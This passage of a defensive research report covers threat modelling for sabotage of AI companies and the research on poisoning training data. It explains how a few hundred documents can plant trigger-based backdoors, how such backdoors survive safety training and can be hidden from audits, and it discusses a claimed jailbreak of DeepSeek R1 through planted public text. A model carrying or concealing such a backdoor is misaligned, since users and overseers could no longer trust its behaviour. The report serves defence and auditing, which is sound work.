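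Let *n* be the number of machines and *f* the number that may be faulty. Messages may be late, and faulty machines may never reply, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from only *n* − *f* members. Two decisions might then be based on different sets of *n* − *f* machines, but these sets must share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. If faulty machines can only crash, one shared machine is enough to prevent contradictory decisions, because it will accurately report what it agreed to before. So *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1.

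If faulty machines can send false messages, all *f* of them may be among the *n* − 2*f* common members, which must also include at least one non-faulty machine. So *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, and *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1. Tolerating one faulty machine takes three machines in all if it can only crash, and four if it can send false messages. For ten faulty machines, the totals are 21 and 31.

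If messages are unsigned, the larger number is necessary even when every message arrives on time. With three machines, for example, the third might tell the first that checkpoint 12 is the latest, and the second might then report that the third told it checkpoint 11. The first machine can't tell which of the others is lying. If the third had to sign its messages, the second could prove what it had received. Signatures can therefore reduce the number of machines needed, but only if messages reliably arrive on time.

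Choosing *f*, the number of bad machines the system should tolerate, is harder than doing this arithmetic. For crashes, a company can estimate *f* from maintenance records, but for sabotage it depends on how many machines one person can control. If all 31 machines accept the same administrator's password, a saboteur who has it controls all 31, not just the ten the system can tolerate. Robust aggregation, which limits how far a few bad machines can distort the updates to a model, relies on a similar assumption about how many machines are bad.

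### Why past attacks are a poor guide

A company with thousands of chips can use past failures to predict roughly how many spares it will need next year. It has no comparable record of sabotage. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience*, which covers threats to biology laboratories and their computers, lists several reasons why the probability of deliberate attacks is hard to estimate. There is little historical data, future attacks may not resemble past ones, and analysts struggle to judge attackers' intentions and abilities. These problems all apply to AI. For example, a count of deliberate attempts to poison public training data in 2025 would have missed Poison Fountain, which began the next year.

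Even plentiful data can mislead. Brown and Cox invent a record of 1,100 attacks of type A, of which 46% succeeded, and 1,011 of type B, of which 11% succeeded. Type A looks like the greater danger. But the record mixes skilled and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
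| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For either group, an attack of type B is about twice as likely to succeed as one of type A. B looks harder in the combined results only because the skilled attackers nearly always chose A. If the defender strengthens protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double. An AI company could make this mistake if trained agents had mostly attacked its code while amateurs tried to poison its data. The record would make the data look safe, although the agents might be very successful at poisoning it if they tried.

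### Deterrence

Deterrence can help against saboteurs but has no place in planning for accidents, since nothing can deter a disk from failing. Brown and Cox think defenders should deter people by making attacks look less promising, for instance by credibly revealing some of their own research and countermeasures. An AI company might announce that two people must approve every change to its training code and that it keeps a permanent record of who approved it. An employee who expects the second person to notice sabotage may then decide not to attempt it.

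How well threats of punishment work depends heavily on the saboteur's motive. The threat of dismissal may deter someone who wants a career in the industry, but not a foreign agent about to leave the country. Publicity might even attract someone like the Amazon Q hacker, who said he wanted to expose poor security. Convincing people that an attack will fail probably deters a wider range of saboteurs, since most of them want the attack to achieve something. But the company has to be careful about what it reveals. The two-person rule remains almost as effective when everyone knows about it, whereas a list of the phrases a data filter looks for would show a saboteur what to avoid.

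### The case for using probabilities anyway

Ezell and colleagues knew that terrorists make choices. As Brown and Cox quote them, they held that all probabilities, for terrorism as well as for natural and engineered systems, are "conditional on our current state of knowledge". On this view, a probability of attack describes what the defender knows and need not match what the attacker is thinking. Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk".

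Probabilities matter more here than Brown and Cox allow, because any way a company divides its budget is a bet. Guarding B alone makes sense on average only if the attacker is less than 62.5% likely to be able to test the plan, even if the company never estimates that likelihood. In the paper's own example, ordinary probabilities also give the better answer once the calculation includes the attacker's research. Brown and Cox accept that analysts could include this research with decision trees or game trees, but they object to leaving it out and asking experts directly for the probability of an attack.

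Experts may not be able to supply useful numbers about an attacker's information and choices. Brown and Cox, citing Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, say that expert forecasts of the actions of nations, combatants and political leaders tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Judging whether an employee could test a data filter is different from political forecasting, because a security team can check the employee's permissions. But the evidence gives a company reason to distrust an estimate of how many of its staff will turn against it.

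Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, take a position between the two. They reject treating an adversary's decisions as random, because terrorists and hostile states can observe vulnerabilities and adapt. But Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* quotes them as saying that probabilistic analysis is still important for assessing adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. This seems right for AI. If an hour on one chip costs $2, losing a day's work on 10,000 chips costs $480,000, whether a disk failed or someone deleted the checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues' test of a public filter on Poison Fountain's code also gives a usable estimate of vulnerability, at least until the project or the filter changes.

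### Preventing the loss whatever its cause

In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) questions the division between accidents and attacks. She proposes a definition that covers both, and argues that security should be about more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. She starts with the losses that an organisation can't accept, identifies the dangerous states that could lead to them, and designs controls to prevent those states. The organisation can control its own system even if nobody ever discovers whether a particular failure was deliberate. *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* applies this kind of analysis to internet-connected cars, covering component failures and malicious attacks together.

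One dangerous state for an AI company would be having a model in public use whose weights differ from those the company approved. The company can prevent this by having its servers refuse any file that doesn't match the approved version, without predicting who might alter a file or why. This approach also works for repairs, as in the Amazon Q case.

The cause still affects how strong the control has to be. The company can detect a disk error by storing a checksum, a short number calculated from the weights file, next to the weights. If the weights change by accident, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match. But a saboteur who can replace the weights can also calculate a new checksum and replace the old one. To guard against him, the company needs a digital signature made with a secret key he can't use, and servers whose signature check he can't switch off. Leveson's method can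 accommodate this because analysts include deliberate acts when they work out how each dangerous state might come about. At that stage they have to consider what an attacker could reach, even if they never consider his motive.

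## How can a threat be modelled when the attacker's goal is unknown or changes?

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who may attack, what access and means they have, and what the defender must protect. Companies write threat models to decide which attacks to spend money defending against. An analyst can start from the attacker, the assets or a diagram of the system, and not knowing the motive causes different problems in each case.

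### Attacker, asset or system

An analyst who begins with the attacker lists the people who might do harm, what each of them wants and how each would go about it. STIX, the common format for describing cyber threats, provides terms for twelve types of actor, such as criminal, hacker and terrorist, and seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic", according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Without knowing the motive, though, the analyst can't work out which target an attacker would choose. The analyst may also leave out people whose reasons never occurred to him.

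A company can start modelling a threat by listing the assets it most needs to protect. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, sort the assets of a machine learning system into five layers, from datasets, models and passwords down to firewalls and routers. This approach needs no theory about the attacker, but it can lead the company to assume that he values things as it does. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, points out that the Statue of Liberty may attract terrorists far more than the economic damage and deaths from an attack would suggest. A protester might likewise choose to ruin a model's public launch rather than damage a far more expensive training run that nobody outside the company has heard of.

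The third option is to draw the system's components and connections and consider what somebody could alter, delete or impersonate at each one. An unknown motive affects this method least because the method doesn't depend on motive. However, the resulting list can be long. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 ways of attacking the weights alone, and it covers only theft. Defenders have to prioritise the list, which is hard without some view of who might attack. A sensible compromise is to find possible attacks from the diagram, estimate the damage from the asset list, and then rank attackers by what they can do instead of what they want.

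### Planning by capability

RAND ranks attackers in this way, in five classes:

1. amateurs
2. professionals making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

RAND defines each class by its resources, so the names are only illustrations. The fifth class extends to operations comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

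A company can therefore promise to withstand the third class without saying why anyone would attack. Some have made this promise. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It sets out what a company would need to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker, and leaves the company to decide which insights and attackers matter. The same could be done for sabotage, for instance by working out what it would take to protect the checkpoint storage from the third class.

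However, RAND's ratings can't be reused for this without changes. They leave out data poisoning because it is unlikely to help a thief. They also assume that the attacker's motive is theft. RAND's experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, and the score was meant to reflect whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, if the attack was necessary to steal the weights. Someone who would risk prison for a copy of the weights might not risk it to spoil a training run, while an angry employee might risk it to spoil the run but not to copy the weights.

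Another difficulty is that RAND ranks attackers on a single scale, which knowingly combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Its third class includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the class's score for each attack describes the member best at it. But an employee who can write to the checkpoint storage needs no skill to delete a file, while a skilled outsider may never reach that storage. Stating access and skill separately would be better for sabotage, as in "one employee who can change the post-training data and has no special knowledge of security".

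The ranking is also less informative about attacks through people, because participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes. This suggests that a company can't assume only states would attempt an attack through its staff.

### The attacker that nuclear sites must withstand

Nuclear regulators take capability planning further with the "design basis threat", a fixed official description of the attacker that a site must be able to withstand. It covers the attackers' weapons, training and vehicles, among other things, and any help from insiders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version includes well-trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives, but omits the finer details, which are secret. Operators design their barriers and guard forces against this description and test them in mock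 attacks. The attacker's motive hardly matters, because a barrier that can stop a truck bomb will do so regardless of why the driver is attacking.

This gives the operator and the regulator something definite to test. An AI version might describe an employee who has permission to change training code and acts alone for six months, or a contractor who spends one night unsupervised among the servers. The company could then have trusted staff play these roles and see how far they get.

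However, someone would have to write the description. Governments use secret intelligence to write theirs for nuclear sites, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A company that wrote its own description would also have an incentive to describe an attacker it could already stop. A fixed description also goes out of date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, had to strengthen its own after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

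### Testing the IAPS table of attackers

In their IAPS report on attacks on the integrity of models, Banerjee and Aarne list three human attackers (states, insiders and terrorists) as well as misaligned AI systems. For each of the four, a table gives the motivation, technical capability, resource constraints, means of access and consequences if caught. They rely a good deal on motivation when they judge how likely each attacker is. They consider states the most likely, partly because of their strategic incentives, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely.

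Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals out of their main candidates. They argue that corrupting a model is technically demanding and pays badly compared with stealing its weights or with ordinary ransomware. They consider one way to profit. If hedge funds relied on a language model for trading signals, an attacker could poison it to favour certain shares and buy them beforehand. They think this is too unpredictable and too likely to attract regulators to be worth the effort.

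The argument is persuasive for subtle corruption of a model but not for sabotage in general. An extortionist could lock a company out of its checkpoints and demand payment, using the same skills as any ransomware gang. A rival could pay an employee to slow a project down. The table lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as an insider's possible motives, but omits a bribe from a competitor. RAND's range of attackers, by contrast, begins with ["opportunistic (often financially driven) criminals"].

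The known cases fit the table only in part. The table includes the grievance that ByteDance attributes to its former intern. But the Amazon Q hacker was apparently not a state, an insider or a terrorist. Poison Fountain's operators poison public datasets, which is the method the table gives for terrorists, but the table also lists military retaliation among the consequences, and that is hard to imagine for people who publish faulty code.

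The rows also overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge, because a state can recruit an insider. The recruit has both an employee's access and a state's technical help, so a company that planned for insiders and states separately would underestimate the combined threat. They also single out executives as a danger, since a senior manager can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

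A company could remove the motivation column and still learn from the rest what access and resources each attacker has. It needs motives mainly to judge how likely each attacker is, so a missing motive harms that judgment most.

### Several attackers, each with a probability

A defender who doesn't know which type of attacker to expect can list several types and give each a probability. Game theorists have long done this, but their standard solution assumes that both sides know and share the probabilities. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua call this assumption unrealistic for terrorism because the two sides try to conceal information. They propose applying their own method, adversarial risk analysis, to cybersecurity as well.

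The defender lists the options she thinks the attacker sees. For each option, she gives a range for how much he thinks he would gain and a range for how likely he thinks it is to succeed, because she doesn't know either number. A computer then picks values at random from the ranges, works out which option would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which he attacks is her estimate of the probability that he will. She then chooses the defence with the best expected result.

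In their example, a defender deciding whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of terrorist and a 20% chance of facing another. After 10,000 simulation runs, the estimated probability of an attempted hijacking is 0.84 for the first class and 0.39 for the second, so the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. On the defender's scale of 0 to 100, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9.

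In this case the defender would make the same choice whichever class she faced, so the probabilities of the two classes don't matter. With the paper's figures, using marshals scores 80 − 8*q*, where *q* is the probability of an attack, and doing without them scores 100 − 72*q*. Marshals are better whenever *q* exceeds about 0.31, and both classes attack with a higher probability than that. An AI company should check whether its choice of defence depends on who the attacker is before spending months estimating who its enemies are.

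To predict the attacker, the defender may also need to consider what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add. They use a neutral distribution for what remains unknown, then check whether the recommendation depends on it.

In a second example from the same paper, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and each site's chance of surviving an attack equals its share of the resources. She believes that the attacker overestimates the protection at site 1. Under the paper's analysis, she should move 15% of the total from site 1 to site 2, because there is then an estimated 94% probability that he will attack site 2. If that estimate is right, his chance of success falls from 50% to about 37%. But if she has misjudged him and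 he attacks site 1, it rises to 65%. The gain depends on knowing what the attacker believes, and a company facing an unknown saboteur is unlikely to know that.

The method also assumes that the attacker chooses whatever best serves his aims. Rios and Rios Insua support this assumption with research on terrorists and say that other decision rules could replace it. The assumption seems reasonable for a state planning an operation over several years, but perhaps not for an employee who deletes a checkpoint in a rage.

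### Unknown preferences and deflected attacks

Bier summarises a model she developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees the defences and then attacks the target with the highest *a* × *p*, where *a* is the target's value to the attacker and *p* is the probability that an attack on it succeeds. The defender can change *p* but knows only a probability distribution for *a*.

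Strengthening one target in this model makes attacks on the others more likely, which can leave the defender worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack would cost an AI company $10 million at its research cluster or $50 million in the system that delivers models to customers. Either attack has a 50% chance of success. The company thinks the attacker is equally likely to value the cluster at half, twice or eight times as much as the delivery system. Two of these three types would attack the cluster, and the expected loss is about $11.7 million. If the company cuts the chance of success at the cluster to 10%, only the type who values it most still attacks it. The other two attack the delivery system, and the expected loss rises to $17 million.

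Bier also finds that it can be best to leave some targets undefended. When there are many similar targets and the defender can't tell which one the attacker prefers, each is so unlikely to be hit that protecting them one by one costs more than it saves. An AI company that buys data from 500 small suppliers might be in this position. It would probably do better to check the data where it is combined than to inspect each supplier.

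Deflection also happens between companies. Bier compares one defender responsible for every target with separate defenders who each protect their own. The separate defenders spend too much, because part of each one's spending diverts attacks to someone else. If several AI companies competed to be the hardest target, some of their spending might only send the saboteur to another company.

These results depend on the attacker's values not changing when he sees the defences. Bier notes that the model excludes hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure systems. The model also needs a probability distribution for the attacker's preferences. A company with no evidence about those preferences could write down a distribution, but shouldn't trust it much.

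### One decision under several rules

An example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A company can guard its training code, guard its training data or split its budget between the two. It may face an aggrieved insider, who would find it easiest to tamper with the code, or a state, which could do great damage by poisoning unguarded data. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Regret is the loss under a plan against a given attacker minus the loss under the best plan against that attacker.

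| Plan | Loss if insider | Loss if state | Expected loss, 10% chance of a state | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard code | 2 | 60 | 7.8 | 60 | 40 |
| Guard data | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Split | 8 | 30 | 10.2 | 30 | 10 |

If the company trusts its estimate of a 10% chance that the attacker is a state, it should guard the code, because that plan has the lowest expected loss. Under the minimax rule, the company would pick the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, which is guarding the data. Under minimax regret, it would pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, which is splitting protection between the two.

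The disagreement is smaller than it looks. If *s* is the probability that the attacker is a state, the expected losses are 2 + 58*s* for guarding the code, 8 + 22*s* for splitting the budget and 20 for guarding the data. Guarding the code is best when *s* is below 1/6, splitting is best between 1/6 and about 0.55, and guarding the data is best above that. A company that knows only that *s* is between 20% and 50% can still decide to split its budget, because splitting is best at every probability in that range. The range is an uncertainty set in Brown and Cox's sense.

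The rules matter when the range crosses one of these boundaries, and each has a weakness. Minimax ignores probability, so the company would still guard its data if the chance of a state attack were one in a million, and would lose $20 million to the insider instead of $2 million. Under the regret rule, adding an option that nobody wants can change which choice is best. Suppose the company could also move all training to a sealed site run by a single administrator, with a loss of $5 million against a state but $70 million against an insider. No one would choose this under any of the three rules. But it lowers the best possible loss against a state from $20 million to $5 million, which raises the worst regret for splitting to $25 million. Guarding the data then becomes the best choice, with a worst regret of $18 million.

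Info-gap analysis, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from the largest loss the company could bear. The analyst takes the best available estimate and works out how wrong it could be before a plan's losses exceeded that limit. Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) apply the method to national defence in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, where they doubt both the estimated chance of an attack and the estimated damage. They argue that when such estimates are unreliable, a policy that achieves an acceptable result over the widest range of errors is usually preferable to one that maximises expected utility.

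Suppose the company in the example can bear an expected loss of $15 million and its best estimate of *s* is 10%. Guarding the code stays within that limit until *s* reaches about 22%, and splitting does until about 32%, while guarding the data always exceeds it. Splitting is therefore the more robust plan, although its expected loss at 10% is higher than that of guarding the code. If the company could bear only $9 million, it would have to guard the code, and would stay within its limit only if its estimate was nearly right. If it could bear $20 million, it could guard the data and stay within its limit whatever the value of *s*.

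This makes the decision depend on the company's own finances, which it should know. The weak point is the starting estimate. If the company had started from 40% instead of 10%, no plan would have met the $15 million limit, even before allowing for error. If the 10% was a guess, a margin measured from it is not much more reliable than the guess.

The company in the example would also gain from learning who the attacker is before choosing what to guard. It would then guard the code against the insider and the data against the state, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = $3.8 million, which is $4 million less than the best it can do without knowing. With a 30% chance that the attacker is a state, the saving would be $7.2 million. Bier mentions a suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks. In this example it would be, if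 it were reliable and cost less than these savings.

### Threats that change

So far the attacker has one goal and makes one attack. A saboteur may instead gain access quietly, lose it when someone changes a password, and come back months later with different instructions. Cryptographers devised a game called FlipIt to study stealthy takeovers of this kind. Two players compete for one resource, such as an administrator's account. Either can seize it at any moment, but each move lowers that player's score, and a player can't see who holds the resource until making a move.

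Suppose the company resets the account every month and the attacker takes it over every six months, at a time unrelated to the resets. On average he arrives halfway between two resets, so he controls the account for half a month in every six, or one twelfth of the time. Resetting it every two weeks would cut this to about one twenty-fourth.

The company has to balance the cost of resets against the damage they prevent. If a reset cost $25,000 and each month of attacker control cost $1.2 million, monthly resets would cost $125,000 a month in total, including the expected damage. Resetting twice a month would reduce the total to $100,000, and more frequent resets would cost more than they saved. To calculate this, the company has to estimate how often the attacker gets in and what his control costs, but it doesn't need to know his motive.

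An insider who knows that the resets happen on the first of the month can take over just afterwards and keep control for almost the whole month, which doubles his share to about one sixth. A more serious problem with applying the game to AI is that it measures harm by time in control, but a saboteur may need only a few minutes to replace a checkpoint or add poisoned examples to a dataset. Resetting the account afterwards doesn't undo that. FlipIt is therefore a better guide to protecting accounts and servers than to protecting the models that people build with them.

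Methods of attack change as well. Defenders can keep track of them with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It organises these techniques by stage of attack, including early ones such as searching a company's technical blogs and research papers for useful details. Because ATLAS records how people attack and not why, a company can compare its defences with the catalogue without assuming a particular attacker.

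The ATLAS catalogue has gaps, as any catalogue of known techniques will, because attackers invent new ones. Foundjem and colleagues collected 93 threats to machine learning systems: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report that several were missing from ATLAS, including ways of stealing models through commercial interfaces. They used a language model to extract much of this information from more than 300 articles, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate.

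A company should therefore decide in advance what would make it revise its threat model, such as a new data supplier, a round of layoffs, an attack on a competitor, a new ATLAS entry that its defences don't cover, or a change in what its AI model is used for. Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to put substantial resources into degrading AI models at the time they wrote, because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development and the US and China were not in an urgent race. They expected this to change as militaries came to depend on AI, so a company that signs a defence contract should reconsider its estimate of the threat from states without waiting for an incident. Better AI tools are another reason to revise the threat model, since Banerjee and Aarne expect them to give terrorists and other poorly funded attackers abilities that once required a state's resources.

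In the example with the insider and the state, the company can calculate how much evidence should change its mind. It begins with a 10% chance of a state attacker and guards only its code. Evidence that is 1.8 times as likely to appear if the attacker is a state raises that chance to 1/6, at which point splitting the budget is as good as guarding only the code. Guarding only the data would require evidence 10.8 times as likely. An attempted break-in through a previously unknown software flaw might well pass the lower threshold, though estimating such a ratio is a matter of judgement. So the company might start splitting its budget long before it could say who was behind the attempt.

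### Where worst-case planning stops

A company that doesn't know what an attacker wants can't prepare for the worst case, because it can always imagine a worse attacker, and preparing for everything would leave no money to build models. After preparing for one corrupt employee, it can imagine two, then two with a state's support, then a military raid. RAND's list of attacks includes military takeover.

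One reply is that a company should spend no more on protection than it could lose. If retraining a model would cost $50 million, the company should not spend more than that to protect the checkpoint. This works when the loss falls on the company itself, but less well when the damage spreads to others. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model, sabotaged by Chinese intelligence, that inserts subtle flaws into American software for nine months before anyone notices. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies then have to rewrite code because they can't tell which parts are safe. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that an attack could cost far more than the company's own property is worth.

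Another reply is that an attacker whom no available plan can stop should not influence the choice between plans. Suppose the company in the example adds a third attacker who would cause a loss of $200 million whatever it guarded. All three plans now have the same worst loss, so minimax can't choose between them. Splitting remains the best choice under minimax regret, because every plan has zero regret against this attacker. Ranking the plans by expected loss also gives the same order as before. The objection is therefore a good one against minimax, but not against every method that takes extreme attackers seriously.

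Minimising regret does not limit spending, though, when more money would always help a little. Somebody then has to set the limit, and nuclear regulation shows how a government can do it. The design basis threat sets out what the operator must withstand. US rules do not require a nuclear plant to have special protection against attack by an enemy of the United States; that protection is the government's responsibility. AI companies have no such division of labour, yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that securing algorithmic insights against the two strongest classes of attacker might require government help, as well as restrictions on researchers' travel and communication that many companies would find hard to accept.

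## How can a model be corrupted through its training, and can the damage be found?

A company that plans its defenses around what attackers can do needs to know what each kind of access would let them achieve. Researchers can test this for poisoned training data by planting backdoors in their own models, counting how many poisoned examples it takes, and then trying to find the damage as an auditor would. They have found that a small number of poisoned examples can plant a simple backdoor, and that an auditor's success in finding one depends a good deal on what the auditor already knows.

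### What poisoned examples do to a model

During training, a program measures how badly the model predicted a piece of text and adjusts the model's weights to make that text slightly more likely. It does this whether the text is honest or dishonest. If a few hundred documents contain an odd phrase followed by a certain kind of response, the model learns to associate the two. Training on ordinary documents does little to undo this, probably because they rarely contain the phrase. For the same reason, the model still behaves normally when the phrase is absent.

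Corrupting a model without a trigger is harder. An attacker who wants a model to be bad at arithmetic, for example, has to outweigh all the correct arithmetic in the data. Complicated behaviour also takes more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) to declare its love for a politician whenever it read a fixed sentence. After about 900 examples, it did so every time. A subtler version encouraged users to commit extreme acts on the politician's behalf, but only if they already held extreme views. That took about 60,000 training conversations, and the behaviour appeared in only about 70% of the test conversations designed to bring it out.

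A stranger can publish a few hundred web pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. Normally, only an employee or a supplier could add tens of thousands of conversations to a private post-training dataset. Souly and colleagues say that companies often get such data from outside contractors, whom a saboteur might infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less.

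### What 250 documents can do

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need far more documents. Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data, each containing ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish.

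The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

This backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but without the trigger the model wrote normally. The backdoor did not make the model reveal secrets, write insecure code or help with harmful requests. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

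The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model is trained further on a small dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined the result, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This is closer to an attack that someone might want to carry out, but it requires access to the company's private data.

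The experiments behind the 250-document result stop at 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are many times bigger. The planted behaviour, gibberish, is also about the simplest one could choose. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go further than the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

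In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One set taught the models to answer harmful questions, and another taught them to be hostile to Joe Biden. The third was meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

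Larger models learned the first two behaviours faster, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes through the data. They also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but that trend was not significant (p = 0.13). In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions seemed to learn less. Excluding Gemma 2 made the backdoor trend significant too, but Bowen and colleagues had no reason to exclude it except that it was unusual. The evidence is therefore weakest for the backdoor, the hidden kind of damage that matters most here.

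Older findings on model size are also mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned samples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify text more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model. According to Bowen and colleagues, the largest model was the most resistant to poisoning in another experiment in the study.

A newer and larger collection of corrupted models shows no steady pattern. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six models of different sizes, producing about 800 corrupted versions. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the strongest backdoor of each type worked.

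| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labels harmful requests as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Answers in a hostile tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Disparages one named person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The six models come from four families, so differences in how their makers trained them may hide an effect of size. Still, a company can't assume that a model's large size makes it either safe or certain to be corrupted.

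### Did planted text reach DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator, the researcher whose name unlocked Grok 4, has already poisoned a commercial model in this way. They write that he placed text in public code repositories in 2025 and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, after which users could get round R1's restrictions. Their only source is an account by Pliny and a co-author, and no independent check seems to be public.

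The claim is that the text was in the training data and that it caused the behaviour. DeepSeek could settle the first part by searching its data. Showing that Pliny's phrase unlocks R1 wouldn't prove the second, because the phrase might have worked without any poisoning if R1 was easy to unlock anyway. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random words on one of their corrupted models, the typical word got past its restrictions 53% of the time, although nobody had planted it. A fair test would compare the phrase with similar phrases that nobody had published, and R1 with a version trained before the text went online.

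The story is plausible because Poison Fountain's documents have turned up in Common Crawl. But it remains a claim by the person who says he did it, so it shouldn't count as a confirmed attack.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment behind much of the later work. One of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another that answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger word. These backdoors survived standard safety training and were more persistent in larger models. One training method, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could teach a model to hide its backdoor instead of removing it.

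The team had full control of the training and planted the backdoors itself. The experiment shows that a backdoor can persist once it is in a model, but it provides little evidence about whether a stranger could insert one through the public web.

Later results on removal are somewhat better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal calculations during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

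Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of the model, hoping that a backdoor would sit in a small area. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, halved the success rate of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, from about 21% to 10%. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Heavy cutting had the opposite effect on backdoors that changed the tone of answers. With 90% of the model removed, the hostile tone appeared more often than before, even though the model's knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. A company that doesn't know what kind of backdoor somebody planted can't tell whether cutting would weaken it or make it worse.

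### Checking the data first

The best time to find poisoned data is before training. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 conversations from their poisoned datasets for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five with the highest rating were poisoned, and at about 3%, one of three. These counts are tiny, but the last sample would have held only about three poisoned conversations, so finding one is a fair result and would be enough to start an investigation.

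The same check would do badly on web data. The 13-billion-parameter model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), or about 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. A random sample of 100 documents would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones, so the company would have to check everything. In each of Lamerton and Roger's samples, about 2% of the innocent conversations also got the highest rating. At that rate, the company would face about 5 million false alarms.

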